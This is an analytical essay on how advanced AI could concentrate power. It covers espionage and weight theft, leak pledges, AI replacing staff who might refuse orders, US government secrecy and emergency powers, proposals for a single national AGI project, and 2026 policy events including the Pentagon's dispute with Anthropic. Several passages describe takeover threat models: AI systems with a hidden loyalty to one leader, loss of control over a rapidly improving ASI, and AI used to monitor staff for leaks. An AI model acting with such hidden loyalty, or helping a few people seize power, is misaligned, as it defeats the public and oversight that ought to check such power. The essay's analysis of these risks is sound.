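In some respects, a modern AI developer has more to fear from one disloyal engineer than the Manhattan Project did. The Soviet Union still had to produce plutonium after it obtained a bomb design, which was an enormous task, while a rival with enough chips can use stolen model weights immediately. Developers therefore have reason to guard weights more closely than the Manhattan Project guarded its drawings, as they already try to do against outside thieves.

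*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that spying will matter most if AI advances through a few key insights, because these are easy to pass on, and less if it advances mainly through more compute. Even then, spies could help a rival, because large training runs need many small adjustments to succeed and 10,000 pages could describe a lot of them. Spies would find it much harder to pass on "research taste", the sense of which problems are worth attempting. People learn it by working with good researchers, so a rival would do better to hire those researchers.

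AI engineers' motives also differ from those of the atomic spies. In the 1940s, Soviet communism had followers among educated people all over the world, and no government now inspires comparable loyalty among AI engineers. The essay suggests that nationalism or a belief in open-source software might motivate some of them, and that money could matter more than it did in the Manhattan Project, because stealing from a company usually carries lighter penalties than atomic espionage. A leaker who believed in open source would presumably publish what she took. The atomic spies secretly gave what they took to one government, so for some years the world had two nuclear powers instead of one, which is far short of dispersal.

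Efforts to keep spies out can backfire. The United States deported the Chinese-born aerospace engineer Qian Xuesen over unproven allegations of spying, and he went on to build missiles for China. According to the essay, a conscientious AI developer with strict background checks could also lose good researchers to a less careful rival.

### Relying on principled leakers

In 2013, a few months after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA), *Snowdenizing UFAI*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, suggested that researchers pledge to fight unsafe AI projects from inside, with outside allies, or by revealing the risks to the public. (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI", meaning AI that doesn't share human values.) The benefit was supposed to come mainly from the threat of leaks, because managers who couldn't trust their staff would hire more cautiously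 and add security rules, which would slow the project even if nobody leaked. The NSA, for example, responded to Snowden by requiring two people to be present when anyone opened sensitive files.

Several readers thought the pledge would do harm. A secret project could avoid hiring anyone who had signed, and would then have fewer people who cared about safety. A leak might also lead the government behind the project to hurry, since its rivals would now know about it. One reader preferred a promise of financial help to anyone who suffered for exposing a danger, which would make leaking easier without identifying possible leakers in advance.

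Another commenter argued that people rarely leak. About five million people in the United States held high-level security clearances, and the commenter guessed that only 10 or 20 had leaked for ethical reasons in two decades. The post's author answered that even one likely leak makes managers nervous. That may be true, but it is not much of a barrier if the managers continue anyway, and another reader observed that government surveillance programmes were still growing.

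The chance that a secret leaks depends heavily on how many people know it. If each of n people has an independent chance p of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

The commenter's higher guess, 20 leaks among five million people, implies a p of 0.000004. If one in 1,000 Manhattan Project workers had spied for the Soviet Union, slightly above the true share, p would be 0.001.

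| People who know the secret | Chance of a leak at the commenter's rate | Chance of a leak at one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 63% |
| 100 | 0.04% | 10% |
| 20 | 0.008% | 2% |

Neither rate is a forecast. Most people with clearances never learn anything they would consider worth exposing, so the rate among those who discover a plan to seize power could be far higher. The atomic spies had a foreign intelligence service ready to receive their papers. Still, at either rate, a project where 20 people know the secret is much less likely to leak than one where 1,000 do.

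A leaker also has to convince people. If an engineer announced that her company's secret model was doing years of research in months, many would assume she was repeating marketing. She would need internal documents or records of what the model had done, and a company could limit who saw them by giving each team only a small part of the work.

### When AI can replace the staff

All these routes depend on the leader needing the people who object. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this need. Even dictators have always needed soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and those people could refuse. If AI systems can do the same jobs, a leader no longer has to persuade or pay so many people. The danger is greatest if the systems obey that leader alone, whether openly or through a hidden loyalty.

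The argument is especially strong for AI developers, because software engineering and AI research are among the first jobs their models have learned to do. An AI system that does an engineer's work can't resign or join a competitor, and the developer can retrain it if it refuses. A leak also becomes less likely as fewer people know the secret, and the company could use AI to search its staff's messages for signs of one.

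Claude is quickly taking on more of Anthropic's engineering and research work, according to the company's own figures. *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its products and systems in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's September post on measuring the pace of AI development says that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the 26% figure deserves some caution, but only a very large error could explain such an increase in six months.

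The share of code that AI writes is easily mistaken for the share of engineers a laboratory could do without. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a laboratory's 1,000 engineers spend half their time writing code and AI comes to do 80% of that coding. The laboratory would still need 600 people to do the same work, because the other half of the job, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results, hasn't changed. If 900 of the original 1,000 refused to continue, the remaining 100 could work at only a sixth of the old pace. For them to keep up the old pace, AI would have to do 90% of the whole job. The example leaves out the time people spend checking AI's code, which makes the staff even harder to replace.

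Other evidence suggests that developers have not reached that point. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but that people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. In an independent test, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The test covered only two cases, but it fits the companies' accounts, in which AI is better at carrying out research than at deciding what to do or judging whether the answer is right.

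In late 2026, a frontier developer would probably struggle if most of its researchers walked out. How long this will last is uncertain. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and this barrier can weaken before AI replaces everyone, because a leading developer needs only enough AI to manage with the staff who are willing to stay. Those staff might be few, but OpenAI's experience in 2023 suggests they could be most of the company.

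Engineers therefore probably have more bargaining power now than they will later. They could use it to demand protections that would outlast it, such as the right to speak to regulators, or outside evaluators whom the chief executive can't dismiss. *Pacing the Frontier* directed its request to the government and asked nothing of the signatories' employers.

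## When the single actor is a government

The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* turned to the US government because it has powers that no company has, but it could also use those powers to take the best AI for itself. A state that wanted a capability monopoly could make research secret, ignore competition law, guard the models with its own security services and threaten leakers with prison. American law limits each of these powers, though Congress could remove many of the limits, and China's government faces fewer limits.

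### Secret research

US officials normally classify information under a 2009 executive order. The order covers only information that the government owns, controls or commissions, and it exempts basic science with no clear connection to national security. It therefore does not cover methods that a company develops with its own money, unless the government takes control of them.

Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is "born secret", meaning it is secret as soon as anyone thinks of it, whoever that person works for. Congress could pass a similar law for AI, but the First Amendment might prevent the government from enforcing it against publishers. In 1979, a judge stopped the magazine The Progressive from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published much the same information.

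The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the US government forbid inventors from disclosing what is in their patent applications. In 1978, officials used it against a cipher by the computer scientist George Davida, but withdrew the order within months, after protests. The Act wouldn't apply to a developer that keeps its methods as trade secrets instead of applying for patents.

An informal request may work better. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) describes a New York Times report that the National Security Agency (NSA) wanted the two companies to stop this research and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. The New York Times relied on unnamed sources, and neither the NSA nor the companies have confirmed its report. US agencies have confirmed that several AI companies told them of discoveries affecting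 some encryption now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies also said the discoveries pose no immediate and widespread threat.

If the New York Times is right, the government obtained something close to a classified research programme without using any formal power. But the request covered one subject, and the companies could presumably have refused.

### Competition law and emergency powers

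The Sherman Act doesn't bind the federal government. In Postal Service v. Flamingo Industries (2004), the Supreme Court held that nobody could sue the Postal Service under the Act, because it is part of the government. A federal AI laboratory could therefore hold a monopoly indefinitely without breaking antitrust law.

A company that works for the government has no such general immunity. Federal enforcers can decide not to sue it, but states and customers can still sue unless an approved agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act or a new statute protects it. Congress can grant such protection quickly. In 1966, it let two American football leagues merge by adding a short provision to a tax bill.

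The Defense Production Act also allows the president to make companies accept government orders and fill them before others. A president could use it to send scarce chips to a favoured developer. The Act is much less likely to let a president take over a company. In Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. If Congress did authorise a seizure of AI companies, the government would still have to pay their owners.

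### Security

A company probably can't protect its weights from the most capable states without its government's help. The government could put the model in military buildings and have the NSA defend the networks. Companies with classified contracts must already follow the National Industrial Security Program, which sets rules for their premises and computers and allows inspections. But a developer that does no classified work doesn't have to follow those rules.

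Government security also fails. In 2015, officials revealed that hackers had stolen records on more than 21 million people, mostly from background checks, and a year later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the NSA's hacking tools. A national project might still be harder to steal from than a company. It might also sell nothing to the public, which would leave rivals without answers to use for distillation.

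Technical limits on the model's owner would become weaker, because the government could appoint the key-holders for its own model.

### Clearances and criminal penalties

Staff on a secret project would need security clearances, which normally go only to citizens. Many leading AI researchers are foreign, so a project that enforced this rule strictly would lose some of the people it most needed. In Department of the Navy v. Egan (1988), the Supreme Court said nobody has a right to a clearance and gave officials wide discretion to refuse one. Officials could use that discretion to keep out people who seemed likely to object.

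The Espionage Act allows up to ten years in prison for each unauthorised disclosure of defence information, and much longer sentences for passing it to a foreign government. Courts have not accepted a disclosure's benefit to the public as a defence. The Manhattan Project's spies also risked severe penalties, so such laws don't stop everyone.

Cleared staff can still resign, since the government can't ordinarily force civilians to stay in their jobs. But they couldn't take classified methods to a rival. Intelligence employees can report an urgent concern to Congress through an inspector general. This is safer than going to the press, but it depends on officials who may want the project to continue.

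### The case for one national project

Some people want the government to use these powers to build its own advanced AI. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted and defended such a project in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*.

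Supporters of a single government project argue that only a government can keep the weights and the most important methods from Chinese spies. They also think one project would lead China by more than several competing companies could, because it could pool their chips and researchers. If effective compute at the frontier quadruples every eight months, four equally large companies that combined their compute in one training run would gain about eight months of progress. They would gain this only once, and only if their chips could work together efficiently.

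Their third argument is that a longer lead would leave room for caution. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one or two years, unlike one of one or two months, might let the project pause to solve safety problems. Merging the American companies would also end the race between them. However, officials who had justified the project by the need to beat China might find it hard to slow down.

### Forethought's objection

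In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), written for the research organisation Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson found it very unclear whether centralising development would be good overall. They guessed that it would probably be bad because it would concentrate power.

A single Western project would probably reduce racing between Western developers, but its effect on the race with China is unclear. Pooling compute might lengthen the American lead, but the loss of competition might slow research, and China might respond to a national project by speeding up its own. Whether security would improve is also unclear. A single project could have better defences, but it would attract more determined attacks, and the government could help several companies protect their models without merging them.

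If several companies have similar models, customers and the government can turn to another when one behaves badly, and no company can easily overpower the rest. A single government project would remove that check and give its leaders much more power relative to everyone else in the country. This seems the best reason for the government to help companies with security rather than take them over. Such help would keep some of the benefits of a takeover while leaving several developers in place.

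### *The Manhattan Trap*

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind a race to artificial superintelligence (ASI) also make the race self-defeating. ASI is AI far better than people at almost every intellectual task. People who favour racing assume that ASI would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and describe three dangers.

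The first danger is war. ASI would have to defeat nuclear deterrence to be decisive, so China or Russia would regard an American project as a threat to its existence. Either country might keep up by stealing the project's work, but if it could not, it might attack the data centres before the project was finished. A secret project could avoid this, but other countries could see the huge data centres it would need.

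The second risk is loss of control. The AI would have to improve very quickly to defeat every army and every rival AI, leaving its developers little time to learn how to control it. The third risk is that the few people in charge of such a weapon could overpower their own country as well as its enemies, so a race to save liberal democracy from China could destroy it in the United States.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a "trust dilemma", in which each prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so. In their illustration, both states score 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone scores 2, and the other scores 0. If p is the probability that the other state holds back, holding back is better when

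10p > 2p + (1 − p),

which means that p must be above 1/9, or about 11%. Inspections could therefore be far from perfect and still be good enough.

The result depends heavily on the value of winning alone. If that value were 9 instead of 2, p would have to exceed 50%. If it were more than 10, each state would do better to race whatever the other did. Governments that doubt the three dangers might well put the value that high. Jay Clayton, who leads the Trump administration's AI task force, said in October that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026).

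Katzke and Futerman's confidence in inspections also looks less secure now. They expected an ASI project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, but companies train frontier models in the same kind of data centre they use to serve customers. They acknowledge that more efficient methods, or training spread over many sites, would make compliance with a treaty harder to check.

### How close Washington has come

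By December 2026, the US government had not publicly started a national project. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House accord on "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force. On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim to have board committees review compliance by 31 January, according to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026). The companies have made the same promises, but each keeps its own weights, chips and staff.

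The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, centralised policy more than technology. Jay Clayton is also the director of national intelligence, and the force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. It has 120 days to recommend government action on AI, and its charter allows it to propose only federal responses that fall within existing authorities, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says the force will not operate as a research laboratory.

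The force's membership could still affect how competition law is enforced. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson belongs to it alongside the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general, oversees the DOJ's Antitrust Division among others and leads a separate task force meant to protect American AI from foreign states and fraudsters (Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026)). Ferguson and Woodward would have a say in whether to challenge a dominant American developer while helping the government keep the country's lead or protect its technology. There is no evidence so far that this has changed any decision.

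The US-China talks left the two countries' programmes separate. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September the governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue about risks and benefits. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two leaders had agreed that people must remain involved in military decisions that use AI. He added that this wouldn't affect the competition between the two countries. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the agreement in any written statement from the talks. None of this resembles the inspections that Katzke and Futerman have in mind.

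### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over terms of use came closer to coercion. Officials reportedly threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its Claude models without the restrictions the company wanted. In March 2026, the government instead named Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A federal court in California rejected one designation in August, finding that the designation unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

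On 25 September, the DC Circuit upheld the other supply chain risk designation by two votes to one. The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but the ruling doesn't exclude Claude from the rest of the government (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but thought it was enough that Anthropic trained restrictions into Claude and might design it not to perform tasks the Pentagon considered necessary.

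That reasoning lets the military treat a model's built-in refusal as a security risk, however good the developer's reasons for it. This is a problem for anyone who hopes models will refuse to help a government seize power illegitimately. Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, reported that Anthropic has asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that companies could otherwise be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to reconsider.

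The government didn't take Anthropic's weights, chips or staff, and it left itself with fewer suppliers. But other developers now know that they can lose more than one contract if they refuse the Pentagon.

### Courts, Congress and elections

The two Anthropic cases show that courts can restrain the government, though not reliably. Anthropic also waited about five months for its victory in California, which is longer than many leads at the frontier last. A court would be even less likely to act in time against a secret project, because somebody with the right to sue would first have to know about it.

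Congress can refuse to fund a national project, demand information or change the law. Novak reports in *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This* that the Democrats won at least 54 Senate seats and 252 House seats in November, with some races still undecided. That is enough to start investigations and block spending bills, but overriding a president's veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. If an AI project's lead grows quickly, the project could become very hard to control before the next presidential election in 2028.

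### Chips and rival states

No country makes advanced AI chips alone. American companies design most of them. TSMC manufactures the best ones, mainly in Taiwan, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. South Korean companies supply most of the specialised memory. In principle, these countries could refuse to supply a government that was trying to monopolise advanced AI.

Such a refusal would take time to matter. Suppose the United States has 72% of the world's AI compute, capacity doubles every nine months, and all new chips go elsewhere. The American share would fall to 36% after nine months and 18% after 18 months. But existing data centres would keep running, so a project close to success might not need more chips. The United States could also retaliate, because TSMC and ASML depend on American equipment or components. So far, the supply chain has mostly helped the United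 States restrain China. Nvidia's H200 remains the best chip Washington lets China buy, and in November the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's use of chips in other countries' data centres, The Straits Times reports.

Rival states are a stronger check on a global monopoly. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, and China can copy American work, spy on American developers and fund its own research. If the US government took over every leading American developer tomorrow, it would still face a capable competitor, unless AI research sped up more than China could match.

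That competition would do little for Americans who feared their own government. China's best closed models would serve China's government, which has no reason to protect American courts or voters. Chinese open-weight models would help more, since Americans could run them without their government's permission, but China may restrict their export and the United States may ban them. Similarly, the Soviet bomb ended the American nuclear monopoly in 1949, but Americans outside the government still had no control over nuclear weapons.

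A foreign rival can make a domestic monopoly easier to defend, because it gives a government a reason to keep research secret and punish leakers. Two governments could then have advanced AI, with neither able to dominate the other, while the people in each country had no independent developer to turn to.
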